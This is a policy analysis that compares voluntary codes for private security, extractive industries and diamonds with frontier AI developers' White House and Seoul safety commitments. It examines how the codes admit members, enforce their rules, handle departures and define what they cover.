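# What voluntary codes for private security, mining and diamonds teach about AI developers' safety commitments

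## The four codes and the AI commitments compared with them

A multi-stakeholder code is a voluntary set of rules that governments, companies and civil society groups write or oversee together. Four such codes cover trades with a history of killings in badly governed places. The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct deal with private security firms, the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights with oil and mining companies, and the Kimberley Process with rough diamonds. Since 2023, frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have voluntarily promised, at the request of governments, to test their models for dangerous abilities and, in the extreme case, to hold back a model they cannot make safe. The older codes have been running long enough to provide some of the best evidence available on whether companies keep such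 promises, and why.

Montreux and Kimberley are for states, while the International Code of Conduct and the Voluntary Principles are for companies, as the AI commitments are. Applying lessons from what governments did under Kimberley to Google or OpenAI therefore requires some further argument. All four codes bind the states or companies that join them only by a public promise, since none creates a new legal duty by itself.

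### Private security: the Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct

After the Cold War, governments and businesses came to rely on private firms to guard convoys, buildings and officials in war zones. These firms became notorious in September 2007, when employees of the US firm Blackwater, escorting a State Department convoy, shot civilians at Nisour Square in Baghdad. *It's Time for an International Code of Conduct for Private Security Contractors*, by the campaign group Human Rights First in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports that they killed 17 unarmed civilians and wounded dozens. The figure of 17 comes from an Iraqi government investigation; early reports put the dead at eleven. How the shooting began is in dispute. *Private Military Security Companies*, a casebook entry from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes eyewitness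 accounts that guards fired without provocation at people trying to flee, as well as guards' statements that a white car had ignored signals to slow down and that one guard was returning fire.

Switzerland and the Red Cross launched the Montreux talks in early 2006, before Nisour Square, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*. A series of abuses since 2000 had given the impression that security contractors worked outside the law altogether, and the two sponsors wanted governments to state jointly that this was false. Seventeen governments did so in September 2008, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Iraq and Afghanistan.

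The text, which the Red Cross published with a commentary as the ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009), has two parts. Part One lists duties that states already have under human rights law and international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict. It sorts states by their relation to the security firm:

- A contracting state hires the firm.
- A territorial state has the firm operating on its soil.
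- A home state is the one where the firm has its registration or its main management.

A contracting state, for instance, may not give a private firm the powers of the officer responsible for a prisoner-of-war camp. The state is also responsible for violations by a firm that in fact acts on its instructions or under its control. Part Two adds 73 good practices, which include looking into a firm's past conduct before hiring it, considering more than the lowest price, writing respect for humanitarian law into the contract, and licensing and monitoring firms.

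The document states explicitly that no state has to adopt any particular good practice. The duties in Part One exist whether or not a government supports the document, so the 61 states that now support it have committed to very little that they had not already accepted. The document was valuable because, after 2008, a government could hardly argue that the law did not cover contractors.

The Red Cross and the Swiss government had consulted industry and civil society on the Montreux Document, but neither group can join it because it concerns the responsibilities of states. *The Montreux Document and the International Code of Conduct* (Van Amstel and Rodenhäuser, 2016) describes a strong conviction afterwards that companies needed rules addressed to them directly. Lawfare reports that major firms also had a commercial motive, since they worried about what cases like Nisour Square would do to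 their reputations. Companies, governments, human rights organisations, academics and clients of the industry negotiated the International Code of Conduct (ICoC), which 58 firms signed in November 2010.

Its rules on force are specific enough to test a guard's behaviour against. The current text, ICoCA's *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (2021), requires a company to adopt written rules for the use of force and agree them with its client. Staff must take all reasonable steps to avoid force, and any force they use must be strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat. Guards may fire at people only in self-defence or to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. The company must follow the Code even if the client's contract omits it. Other paragraphs cover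 vetting, training, weapons storage, incident reports and grievance procedures for people who have been harmed.

The drafters foresaw that a code without enforcement might achieve little, so the signatories promised to set up independent oversight within 18 months. Agreeing on a charter took 27 months, until February 2013, and the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) opened in Geneva later that year. *The Articles of Association* makes companies, governments and civil society organisations each a "pillar" of ICoCA, with four of the twelve board seats. ICoCA certifies companies, monitors them, including through field reviews, and receives complaints. Its board can suspend a company or end its membership, but ICoCA cannot impose an award on the parties to a complaint.

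### Oil and mining: the Voluntary Principles

Oil and mining companies face the same problem when they hire guards, and in many countries they are also protected by soldiers and police whom they do not command. The Voluntary Principles were a direct response to abuses by private guards and state security services in countries such as Colombia, Nigeria, Indonesia and Peru, as the human rights federation FIDH recounts in *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*. Allegations against companies typically followed the death or injury of employees or other civilians, according to a guide of the same title from MIGA, the World Bank Group's investment insurer.

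The US and British governments brought companies and campaign groups together in 2000. The companies included BP, Shell, Chevron and Rio Tinto, and the campaign groups included Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. Freeman, who led the work for the US State Department, describes the bargain in *The Voluntary Principles at 20*. The campaign groups accepted that companies needed armed protection for their staff and sites, and the companies accepted human rights safeguards on how they dealt with the forces that provided it. A binding law in the companies' home countries looked very unlikely at the time, so a voluntary text was what the parties could get. They drafted it in under a year and launched it without an agreed system of governance or accountability, which Freeman considers a flaw.

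The Principles have three parts, covering risk assessment, relations with public security forces, and relations with private ones. The risk assessment part was new. Before relying on a local army unit, a company should examine the unit's human rights record, whether anyone holds abusers to account, and the causes of conflict in the area. A company that lends the army equipment, such as vehicles, should also consider what else the soldiers might do with it. The type and number of forces a company relies on should match the threat, and they should use force only when necessary.

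Formal conditions of membership date from 2007, seven years after the launch. The current list, approved in December 2025, appears in the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Membership Obligations* (2026). A full participant must promote the Principles publicly, submit an annual report by the end of April, present its successes and difficulties to the other members, and take part in any compliance review that the board requests. The obligations do not include an audit by an outside firm. Members also agree to keep proceedings confidential and not to pass documents to non-members unless the law requires it, so a compliance review can take place without the public, or a community living beside the mine, seeing the file. An earlier version of the conditions, the Initiative's *Voluntary Principles Participation and Accountability Criteria* (2022), listed a dispute resolution process for concerns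 about a participant and the possibility of expulsion. The Initiative's *VPI Governance Rules* (2024) state that the Principles create no binding obligations under domestic or international law.

### Diamonds: the Kimberley Process

During the 1990s, rebel armies in Angola, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo used diamonds to pay for wars that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The diamonds there are alluvial and lie near the surface across wide areas, so they were easy for armed groups to mine and hard for governments to guard. In *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*, Smillie (2005) estimates that "conflict diamonds" made up as much as 15% of world production, which was worth $10 billion a year in the late 1990s. Smillie wrote as a participant, for Partnership Africa Canada, one of the two campaign groups that first exposed the trade.

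An earlier remedy had failed. From 1998 the UN Security Council barred purchases of Angolan diamonds without a certificate from the Angolan government, but smugglers carried the stones to other countries and exported them from there. Importers' records listed Liberia as the origin of billions of dollars' worth of diamonds. A certificate from one country was useless unless every country demanded one. South Africa called governments, industry and campaign groups to a meeting in Kimberley in May 2000. They reached agreement at Interlaken in November 2002, and the scheme began in January 2003.

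The diamond code relies on records because even an expert can rarely tell where a particular diamond came from once a dealer has mixed stones from several places. The government of a producing country must be able to trace diamonds from the mine to the point of export. It issues a certificate for each shipment, which travels in a tamper-proof container. The importing country admits the shipment only if it has a certificate from another participating country, and then confirms its arrival to the exporter. Both countries file trade statistics, so anyone with access can compare one country's reported exports with the other's reported imports.

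Unlike the other three codes, Kimberley bars participants from trading rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, so a country with a diamond business has little choice about joining. The scheme is not a treaty, and at Interlaken government representatives raised their hands instead of signing anything. But almost every serious participant then had to pass new laws to carry it out, most of which set fines or prison terms for offenders. A dealer who breaks the rules can therefore face prosecution at home, even though the code is voluntary internationally.

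The politics were less impressive. Decisions need consensus, so any one government can block them. Campaign groups and companies had negotiated as equals but became observers once the scheme existed. The founding text allowed a country to be reviewed only with its consent. The campaigners accepted the deal anyway. Smillie explains that they thought leaving the talks would probably destroy the process and bring on a consumer boycott that hurt poor miners, while a weak agreement could be strengthened from within. The agreement did become stronger in one respect within months, when the participants set up a committee to examine each country's laws and certificates and dropped countries that fell short.

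### The White House and Seoul commitments

The AI commitments are much younger. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it had secured voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) reported. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight pledges. The companies agreed to:

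1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated images and sound;
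6. publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These pledges differ a good deal in how easily anyone could tell whether a company had broken them. Anyone can check whether a developer published a report with a new model, but it is almost impossible to tell whether it "prioritised" a kind of research. The pledges are also narrow in scope. Those that mention particular models cover only models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading systems at the time. The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them a first step towards binding rules. The founders of the Voluntary Principles,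 by contrast, chose a voluntary text because no law was in prospect.

The British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to them, including Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and all seven companies that had made the White House pledges in July 2023. The central promise, in the full text archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

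A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under the Seoul text, the framework must set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it. The developer must assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, or how close it has come. It must explain in advance which safeguards would reduce the risk and what process it will follow if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the developer commits not to develop or deploy the model at all.

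Suppose, for example, that a developer sets its threshold at a model that enables people with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology to produce a dangerous virus they could not have produced with textbooks and a search engine. Before release, it gives one group of such people the model and another group only the internet, and has specialists grade the plans each group writes. The group with the model does far better, so the model has crossed the threshold. Under its framework, the developer then holds the release until it has filters that block such requests and outside testers have failed to get round them. It also tightens security around the weights, since a thief with a copy could remove the filters.

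In this example the developer wrote the threshold, ran the test and judged the result. The Seoul text allows for outside involvement. Thresholds should reflect input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", and risk assessments should consider outside evaluations, also "as appropriate". Companies may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They may also change their approach, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

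Governments solicited both sets of AI pledges, much as Washington and London had convened the oil companies in 2000. Campaign groups also negotiated with BP and Shell, and got safeguards in exchange for something the companies wanted, but they had no such role in the AI pledges. Neither AI document gives civil society a seat, because neither creates a board, a plenary or a membership. The Seoul signatories undertake only to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in judging risks and checking adherence. A company could meet that pledge by explaining that none of these groups do. For accountability, the Seoul text relies on governance inside each company, whereas the security firms of 2010 had at least promised an outside overseer and a date for it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led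 the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

| Code or commitment | Who is bound | Who governs | Audits | Complaints | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document (2008) | States | No governing body; a forum for exchange since 2014 | None | None | None |
| ICoC (2010) and ICoCA (2013) | Private security companies | Board with four seats each for companies, governments and civil society | Outside certification; field reviews | Open to people harmed and their representatives; no power to impose awards | Suspension or termination of membership |
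| Voluntary Principles (2000) | Oil, mining and other resource companies | Board and annual plenary of governments, companies and NGOs | No outside audit required; annual reports, presentations to members, compliance reviews | Dispute process for concerns about a participant (2022 criteria) | Possible expulsion (2022 criteria) |
| Kimberley Process (2003) | States | Participating governments, by consensus; companies and NGOs observe | Trade statistics and annual reports; at first, reviews only with the state's consent | None for people harmed | Removal from the scheme, and with it loss of trade with participants |
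| White House commitments (2023) | AI companies | No governing body | Outside testing of models; no audit of whether companies keep the pledges | None | None |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | AI companies | No governing body | Outside evaluation "as appropriate"; no audit of whether companies keep the pledges | None | None |

### Three levels of compliance

A code can "work" in at least three senses, and much of the disagreement about these schemes comes from confusing them. A security company that guards convoys can illustrate the differences.

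Paper compliance means having the policies, reports or certificates that a code calls for. For example, the company has a written use-of-force policy, its client has agreed to it, and the training records are in order. An auditor can check these things largely from an office. Certification, a formal finding that a company's systems meet a standard, mostly concerns paper compliance. ICoCA defines it as a finding about a company's "systems and policies", together with confirmation that the company is undergoing monitoring and audits.

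Compliance in practice means acting as the code requires, whether or not anyone is watching. For example, if a car speeds towards a convoy on an empty road, the guard signals, waits and fires only if lives are in imminent danger. ICoCA uses "monitoring" to mean gathering data on whether a company's personnel and subcontractors in fact follow the Code. Monitoring costs more than reading policies and is much harder to do well, because inspectors have the most trouble reaching the places where guards are most likely to shoot.

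Effect is the change in harm or conduct that would not have happened without the code. In the example, fewer people are shot than would have been without it. Good conduct alone does not establish an effect. The guards may have followed the same rules for years because their main client insisted on them, so the code added nothing. Shootings may have fallen because the war wound down. Or the client may have given its most dangerous routes to a cheaper firm that never joined, and the deaths now appear in that firm's record.

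The same levels apply to an AI developer. Publishing a safety framework is paper compliance. A developer complies in practice if it runs the promised tests and holds back a model that crosses the threshold, even when a competitor is about to release its own. Effect is harder to observe than in private security, where researchers can count shootings before and after a firm joins. The thresholds in a safety framework concern disasters that are rare or have never occurred, so several years without one would be weak evidence that the framework had prevented anything.

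## Who joins, who leaves and who is expelled

A code can restrain only the companies or states that belong to it, so it makes sense to read the membership list before the rules. But a long list may mean that membership is valuable or just that it is free. A company that disappears from the list may have resigned, stopped paying, missed a certification deadline, or been expelled because a guard shot someone. ICoCA publishes enough figures to test some of these explanations, while the other schemes publish far less.

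### From signatures to members

Signing the International Code of Conduct was easy. A company endorsed the text and promised to help build an oversight body, and until that body existed, nobody inspected the company. Clapham, Jerbi and colleagues (2013), in *The International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers*, counted 708 signatories in September 2013, up from 58 in November 2010.

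ICoCA opened that same month. Representatives of 135 security companies attended the launch, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICoCA* (2013), and the association soon had 147 company members, about a fifth of the number that had signed the code.

We can only infer why the other 560 or so signatories did not become members. Some probably worked in peaceful countries and had little use for a code about war zones. Others may have signed only because a client wanted them to. Members, unlike signatories, had to pay dues, describe their operations, and accept monitoring, complaints and eventually outside certification. A client who picked a firm from the list of signatories in 2012 most likely picked one that never became a member.

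Some companies continued to present themselves as members of the association when they were not. In mid-2015, its board ruled that the terms "signatory company" and "founding member" had no formal standing, and that a firm that had signed the Code but never applied for membership was not a member and should stop presenting itself as one (ICoCA, 2015). The board also told its staff to contact non-members that displayed the association's logo.

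There is a similar gap among governments. Sixty-one states support the Montreux Document, which places almost no new obligations on them, but only ten governments were members of ICoCA in April 2026, including the newcomers Belize and Panama (ICoCA, 2026). The association's staff presented this to the board as growth from three governments in 2017. But ICoCA (2017) listed seven in October of that year, so governments have joined more slowly than the staff's comparison suggests.

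### What a company must show to get in

A security company can now join ICoCA at one of three levels. A certified member holds a certificate from an outside auditor, and a transitional member is working towards one. An affiliate commits to the Code but does not have to seek certification.

ICoCA (2023) told its board that staff check whether an applicant meets the requirements of the level it has applied for, and whether there is reasonable assurance that it will follow the Code. For the first check they have 550 indicators, spread across the three levels and a list of further improvements. For the second they search company registers, sanctions lists, social media and human rights reports for the company, its owners and its managers, and where appropriate they ask local civil society groups.

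The board makes the final decision on applications, but under a procedure that ICoCA (2023) adopted in October 2023, it can approve them by not objecting. It receives recommendations at the start of a month, and an application succeeds at the end of that month unless the board objects or information is missing. When the procedure was adopted, staff had just recommended approving eleven applications and rejecting one. Board members themselves identified a weakness in the system when they asked how anyone could check a newly founded company with no track record.

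The rules are looser for clients of security firms, such as mining companies, which can join as observers without a vote. In April 2026 ICoCA's board discussed an application from one such client after some members raised concerns. The articles require observers to have "demonstrated support" for the Code, but they do not define that phrase or address past conduct. The staff suggested asking for firmer evidence in future, such as procurement documents that mention ICoCA.

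### A certification deadline that kept moving

ICoCA's members approved a certification procedure in June 2015, and the board gave companies until 1 July 2016 to pass it or lose their membership. ICoCA did not enforce that deadline, and the articles in force during 2017 set it at 30 September 2018. In October 2017 only nine of the 101 member companies held a certificate, so enforcing the original deadline would have left ICoCA with almost no members.

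The general assembly rewrote the rule at the end of 2017. Under the new rule, described in ICoCA's *Transitional Membership Process* (2020), a transitional member has two years to obtain certification, counted from 15 April 2018 or the day it joined, whichever is later. During that time it pays the same dues and has the same vote as a certified member, and it must meet progress benchmarks. If it is still uncertified after two years, it loses member status until it certifies. The board may end its membership sooner if it acts in bad faith. A company that joined at the launch in 2013 could therefore remain uncertified until April 2020, nearly four years past the first deadline, without breaking any rule.

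The pandemic then kept auditors at home. According to ICoCA (2020), companies whose deadline fell at the end of that year could ask for up to six more months if they had a plan, a timetable and an account of how Covid had delayed them. Those that still missed the deadline could become affiliates if they showed a continuing commitment to the Code. The board reserved termination for companies that had not filed that year's self-assessment questionnaire or could not show that commitment.

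| Date | Companies | Certified | Transitional | Affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 101 | 9 | 92 not yet certified | – |
| October 2021 | 101 | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| October 2024 | 157 | 67 | 17 | 73 |
| October 2025 | 177 | 85 | 22 | 70 |

There is a decent case for this patience. ICoCA can monitor an uncertified member and hear complaints against it, but can do neither after expelling it. ICoCA's *2020-2021 Annual Report* (2021) also shows that the number of certified companies rose fivefold in four years while the total stayed flat. The certified share then rose only from 45% in October 2021 to 48% in October 2025, though by April 2026 more than half of the 189 companies were certified.

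The drawback is that a company can now stay indefinitely without certifying. The staff told the board in 2026 that some affiliates never move up because they lack the capacity to meet the international standard or because clients in their market do not ask for it. A company that fails certification usually drops a level but stays in the association.

### Counting the departures

Between September 2016 and October 2017, 23 companies joined ICoCA and 23 left, leaving membership unchanged at 101. This means 23% of the companies left in about thirteen months, or roughly 21% a year.

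ICoCA gave no reasons for these exits. Failed certification probably doesn't explain them, since 92 of the 101 companies that were members in October 2017 also had no certificate. Fourteen of the 23 companies that left were in the first of three revenue bands, which apparently covers the smallest companies, and only two were in the third.

Later records are patchier. ICoCA terminated one company, in South Sudan, in the first quarter of 2023 (ICoCA, 2023). It listed two terminations between January and March 2024 (ICoCA, 2024) and five more by the end of June (ICoCA, 2024). That September, it told its board that three companies were about to receive termination letters (ICoCA, 2024). It then counted three terminations in the last quarter, quite possibly the same three (ICoCA, 2025). The total for 2024 is therefore ten or thirteen, out of about 150 companies. None of these notices includes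 a reason.

ICoCA reported no terminations for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its own totals. Its *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2024) gives 157 companies at the end of October 2024. ICoCA (2025) reports that 34 companies joined over the next twelve months, which should have brought the total to 191. It counted 177, so 14 companies were no longer in the association.

Part of the gap arises because the annual report covers November to October, so up to three of the 14 may be companies whose membership ICoCA terminated in the last weeks of 2024. But even if every company approved in the last quarter of 2024 joined in November or December, at least four companies must have left between January and October 2025. ICoCA (2025) acknowledged departures in June, when it said that the number of affiliates had fallen slightly because companies had moved towards certification or "exited the membership".

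The zero appears in a table of complaints and compliance concerns, so it probably counts only companies that ICoCA expelled for breaking the Code. The quarterly notices seem to have used "terminated" more broadly. If so, little changed in 2025 except what ICoCA called the departures. The 14 departures from 157 companies amount to about 9% a year, close to the rate of terminations in 2024 and less than half the rate in 2016–17.

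These figures are all approximate. In October, ICoCA (2025) told its board that membership had risen from 165 at the June meeting, but the June minutes give 170. ICoCA (2025) had reported the 165 figure in May.

### Why companies leave

Cost is the best-documented reason for resigning. Three companies, from Nigeria, Switzerland and Ukraine, withdrew in 2023 and cited the fees. Two of them were small. At the end of that year ICoCA introduced lower dues for very small companies, and by May 2025 it reported that the change had reduced departures among small firms with shrinking revenues. It published no figures, but we would expect fewer departures after a fee cut if the fees had been driving firms out.

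Departures over unpaid dues are harder to trace, because ICoCA does not report them separately. Its accounts show that members owed it about 141,000 Swiss francs in dues at the end of 2023 and 27,000 a year later. ICoCA may have removed companies that had stopped paying, which would account for many of the terminations in 2024, or it may have become better at collecting dues.

When damaging information about a company comes to light, ICoCA's staff raise it with the company, which usually cooperates. Under its rules, ICoCA can end the membership of a company that cannot or will not remedy a human rights violation. It reported no finding of this kind for any of its terminations in 2023 and 2024, so they do not show whether it expels companies for abuse.

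The public cannot tell from the membership list why a company is no longer a member. In 2015 the board had company names removed from published minutes on membership decisions and made the online register the only public record of approved companies. The register lists only current members, so a firm that could not afford the fee disappears from it in the same way as a firm whose guards beat a villager. Future clients of the second firm would have good reason to want to know why it is gone.

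ICoCA also has a financial reason to keep its members. Company dues supplied about 39% of its revenue in 2024. It spent 266,000 francs more than it received that year and covered the difference from its reserves. There is no record suggesting that money has influenced a disciplinary case, and companies hold only four of the twelve board seats. But because ICoCA depends partly on fees from the companies it oversees, and its government grants are shrinking, it will find it easier to add a cheaper membership class than to expel many members.

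### Kimberley suspensions and removals

A diamond-producing country has much more to lose, because participants in the Kimberley Process may not trade rough diamonds with anyone outside it. The scheme has excluded the Republic of Congo, Venezuela and the Central African Republic from that trade, each in different circumstances.

The Republic of Congo is the clearest case of enforcement. The country lies across the river from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a far larger diamond producer. In 2004 a review mission found that it was exporting more diamonds than its own mines could have produced, and its government could not say where they came from. The scheme removed it that July, a penalty that hurt. The participants readmitted it in 2007, after the government had built a system of controls.

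Venezuela left largely on its own terms. By the mid-2000s it had stopped certifying exports, but its miners were still digging and smugglers took the stones out through Guyana and Brazil. Campaign groups wanted the scheme to expel it. Instead, Venezuela agreed in 2008 to suspend its trade in rough diamonds, and the participants did not clear it to resume until 2016. The suspension was a weak punishment because Venezuela already had no declared exports.

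The Central African Republic lost its right to export diamonds in May 2013, two months after a rebel coalition called Séléka seized the capital. The suspension had more to do with the state losing control of the mines than with deception by officials. From 2015 the participants allowed exports again from certain western areas that met their conditions, and in November 2024 they lifted the rest of the suspension. The suspension blocked legal exports but did not end smuggling. United Nations investigators estimated in 2014 that about 140,000 carats had left the country illegally since it began.

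All three countries were minor producers. Every participant, including the country's allies, would have to agree to exclude a major one. Russia, which mines more diamonds by volume than any other country, remained a participant after invading Ukraine in 2022. The suspensions are good evidence that the Kimberley Process can discipline a small state with few allies, but weak evidence that it can discipline other states.

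### Inactive members of the Voluntary Principles

Under the Voluntary Principles' membership conditions, oil and mining companies can face a milder sanction before expulsion. A participant that fails to submit its annual report, or refuses to engage with other members about concerns, can become "inactive". Expulsion is for a categorical failure to implement the Principles and requires consensus among all the other members, so any one of them can block it.

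No company is publicly known to have lost its membership because of abuses at its sites. This is only limited evidence that none was forced out, because members promise to keep proceedings confidential. To outsiders, a quiet resignation under pressure would look like the result of a merger or a change of strategy.

ICoCA's executive director told the board in April 2026 that some companies in the Voluntary Principles do not yet meet the standards ICoCA would expect, particularly in their supply chains. Such outside judgements are rare. ICoCA is not neutral, because it would like those companies to require its certification from their guards, but it also works with many of them. If the director is right, annual reporting and peer discussion have not kept every member up to the standard that an association with auditors expects.

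### Why the campaign groups walked out

Companies tend to leave quietly. Campaign groups leave with a press release, and their reasons are on record.

Amnesty International, which had helped to create the Voluntary Principles, left them in 2013, as did Oxfam America. Both groups objected to the lack of accountability because, after more than a decade, the initiative still had no robust and independent way to establish whether a member company was keeping its promises. The original bargain was armed protection in exchange for safeguards. If nobody outside a company could check the safeguards, the campaigners could not tell their supporters what they had gained by endorsing the arrangement.

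The departures from Kimberley were more damaging, because the groups that left had started the campaign. Ian Smillie, who had defended the weak agreement of 2002 as something to strengthen from within, resigned from the process in 2009. Global Witness left in December 2011, shortly after participants had cleared exports from Zimbabwe's Marange fields, where security forces had killed miners. The group argued that the scheme had failed over Côte d'Ivoire, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, and that most buyers still could not tell whether their diamonds were financing violence. Partnership Africa Canada, by then called IMPACT, left in December 2017. It argued that governments' internal controls did not provide real traceability and that the certificate gave consumers false confidence.

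That last charge is more serious than a complaint about slow progress. A weak scheme that does a little good is worth supporting while its backers try to improve it, but one that reassures buyers who would otherwise ask questions may do net harm. On this view, a respected campaign group can do harm by staying, even if it votes the right way at every meeting, because its membership adds to the reassurance.

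A coalition made up largely of African organisations remained in the Kimberley Process as observers. It boycotted the process in 2016, when the United Arab Emirates held the chair, and then came back. An international organisation in London or Ottawa can reach newspapers and ministers without a seat at a diamond meeting, but a small group in a producing country may have few other chances to question its own mining officials in front of foreign governments.

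At ICoCA, by contrast, civil society membership rose from about two dozen groups in October 2017 to 60 in October 2025. Campaign groups there have a third of the board, and an outside auditor examines the certified companies, so the two main complaints of 2011 to 2017 apply less. That may be why the groups stay. But ICoCA also runs projects with some of its civil society members, including one with European Union funding that trains local groups to document abuses, and those members have another reason to stay.

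### Enforcement or failure?

Supporters of a code tend to see departures as proof that it is enforced, while critics see them as proof that it is collapsing. If exits came mainly from enforcement rather than collapse, they should follow findings of misconduct, involve large members as well as small ones, and leave the departing member worse off.

The Republic of Congo fits most of that description, but ICoCA's departures mostly do not, as far as anyone can tell. Small companies made up a large share of those leaving in 2016–17. Since then, the only stated reason for leaving has been the cost of membership, and the association responded by lowering the price. This looks more like ordinary customer turnover than discipline. The departures do not quite amount to failure either, because ICoCA has grown by around 18% a year since 2022, helped by clients that require membership in their tenders.

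The case that departures show failure is stronger for the two schemes that lost their best-known critics. But the small security firms left because membership was too expensive for what it brought them, while the campaigners left because the requirements were too lax. A cheaper, less strict code would keep more of the firms and lose more of the campaigners. The total number of members doesn't show whether a code is becoming stricter or laxer, because a new recruit offsets a departed critic.

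A low exit rate is just as ambiguous. ICoCA's staff told the board in 2026 that serious problems at recertification are rare because the companies have met the requirements before and the association monitors them continuously. That may be right, but problems could also be rare because the requirements are easy to meet. Only independent evidence about the companies' conduct can distinguish between these explanations.

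### What leaving would look like for an AI developer

The Seoul commitments have no secretariat, no dues and no procedure for removing anyone. Sixteen companies agreed to them in May 2024, and four more joined later. The list resembles the 708 signatures on the private security code in 2013 more than the 147 memberships that followed. Like the security firms that signed, the AI companies have published promises but do not yet have to admit outside monitors in order to belong.

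The fall from 708 to 147 security firms is not a reliable guide to how many AI developers would join a similar scheme. Many of the missing firms were probably small, while the Seoul list includes some of the richest companies in the world, which could easily afford any plausible fee. The greater burden for them would be giving access to unreleased models, disclosing test results and risking delays. Nobody knows how many of the twenty companies would accept these terms, because nobody has asked them to.

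No one is responsible for checking whether companies that sign the Seoul commitments still do the kind of AI development the commitments cover. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own large models. What remained of the company turned towards selling AI services to businesses, and two months later it signed the Seoul commitments. If a private security company changed this much, ICoCA would have to check whether it still met the association's definition of a security provider.

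The Frontier Model Forum is closer to an association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 as an industry body for safety research and shared practice, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company must develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work.

The first criterion is reasonably testable. The second has the same defect as the "demonstrated support" that ICoCA asks of observers. A company can offer a research paper, a safety team or a well-written policy as evidence, and the existing members decide whether that is enough. ICoCA's board includes governments and campaign groups that can object to an applicant, whereas the Forum's members are all AI developers. The criteria announced at the Forum's launch cover admission but set no test that a company must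 keep passing after it joins.

A developer that wanted to abandon its Seoul promises would have little reason to say so, because it would face no penalty for staying silent and would avoid bad headlines. It could instead loosen its safety framework, which the text allows if it publishes the change, or release a model without the assessment it had promised. For example, a company that had committed to holding back any model that gives novices serious help with a biological weapon could redefine "serious" a year later, release a model that would have failed the old test, and still accurately call itself a signatory.

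Under rules like ICoCA's, the same company might at least drop from certified to transitional status, and customers could see the change, though it would matter only if they cared about the label. The Republic of Congo had a reason to fix its controls because exclusion stopped its lawful diamond exports, whereas a company removed from the Seoul list would lose only its mention in a government document.

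Civil society organisations also cannot resign from the AI commitments in protest, because the Seoul text gives them no seats. Such resignations were the exits that revealed most to the public about the older codes. The nearest equivalent has come from employees. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on the control of future, more capable systems, resigned in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI signed the commitments the following week.

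## Who writes the rules and who can change them

Global Witness left the Kimberley Process over diamonds that Zimbabwean soldiers had killed people to obtain. The scheme did not count them as conflict diamonds, because the governments that wrote the definition had limited it to diamonds used by rebels. Zimbabwe could therefore return to good standing without prosecuting anyone for the killings.

What a member must do to comply depends on what the rules cover, which depends on who must agree to change them. At one extreme, any Kimberley participant can block an amendment, while at the other, an AI developer can amend its safety framework without the consent of anyone outside the company.

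### Marange and the definition of a conflict diamond

The Kimberley Process definition of conflict diamonds has barely changed since 2003. It covers rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance armed conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. A diamond must meet every part of this definition, which excludes diamonds that an army mines and sells to buy rifles, as well as those from mines where company guards shoot trespassers.

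In 2002 the wording fitted the problem reasonably well, because the original campaign had been about rebel armies. It also suited the governments that adopted it, few of which would have accepted a rule that might apply to their own soldiers.

Events in Zimbabwe exposed the gap within a few years. A diamond rush began in 2006 at Marange, in the east of the country, and tens of thousands of people came to dig. In late 2008 the army seized the fields. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2009 that soldiers had killed more than 200 people and were forcing villagers, including children, to mine for them.

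A Kimberley review team visited Zimbabwe in mid-2009 and recommended suspending it from the scheme. That November, the participants instead let Zimbabwe stay but barred exports of Marange diamonds unless a Kimberley monitor approved the shipment. They based the restriction on smuggling and poor controls, because the killings at Marange broke no Kimberley rule. Zimbabwean officials argued that Marange's stones could not be conflict diamonds because the area had no rebel movement, and they were right under the scheme's wording.

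The monitor cleared two supervised sales in 2010. In June 2011 the scheme's chair declared that exports could go ahead, but several Western governments objected that there was no consensus for this. In November the plenary in Kinshasa settled the dispute by allowing exports from mines that met the scheme's control standards.

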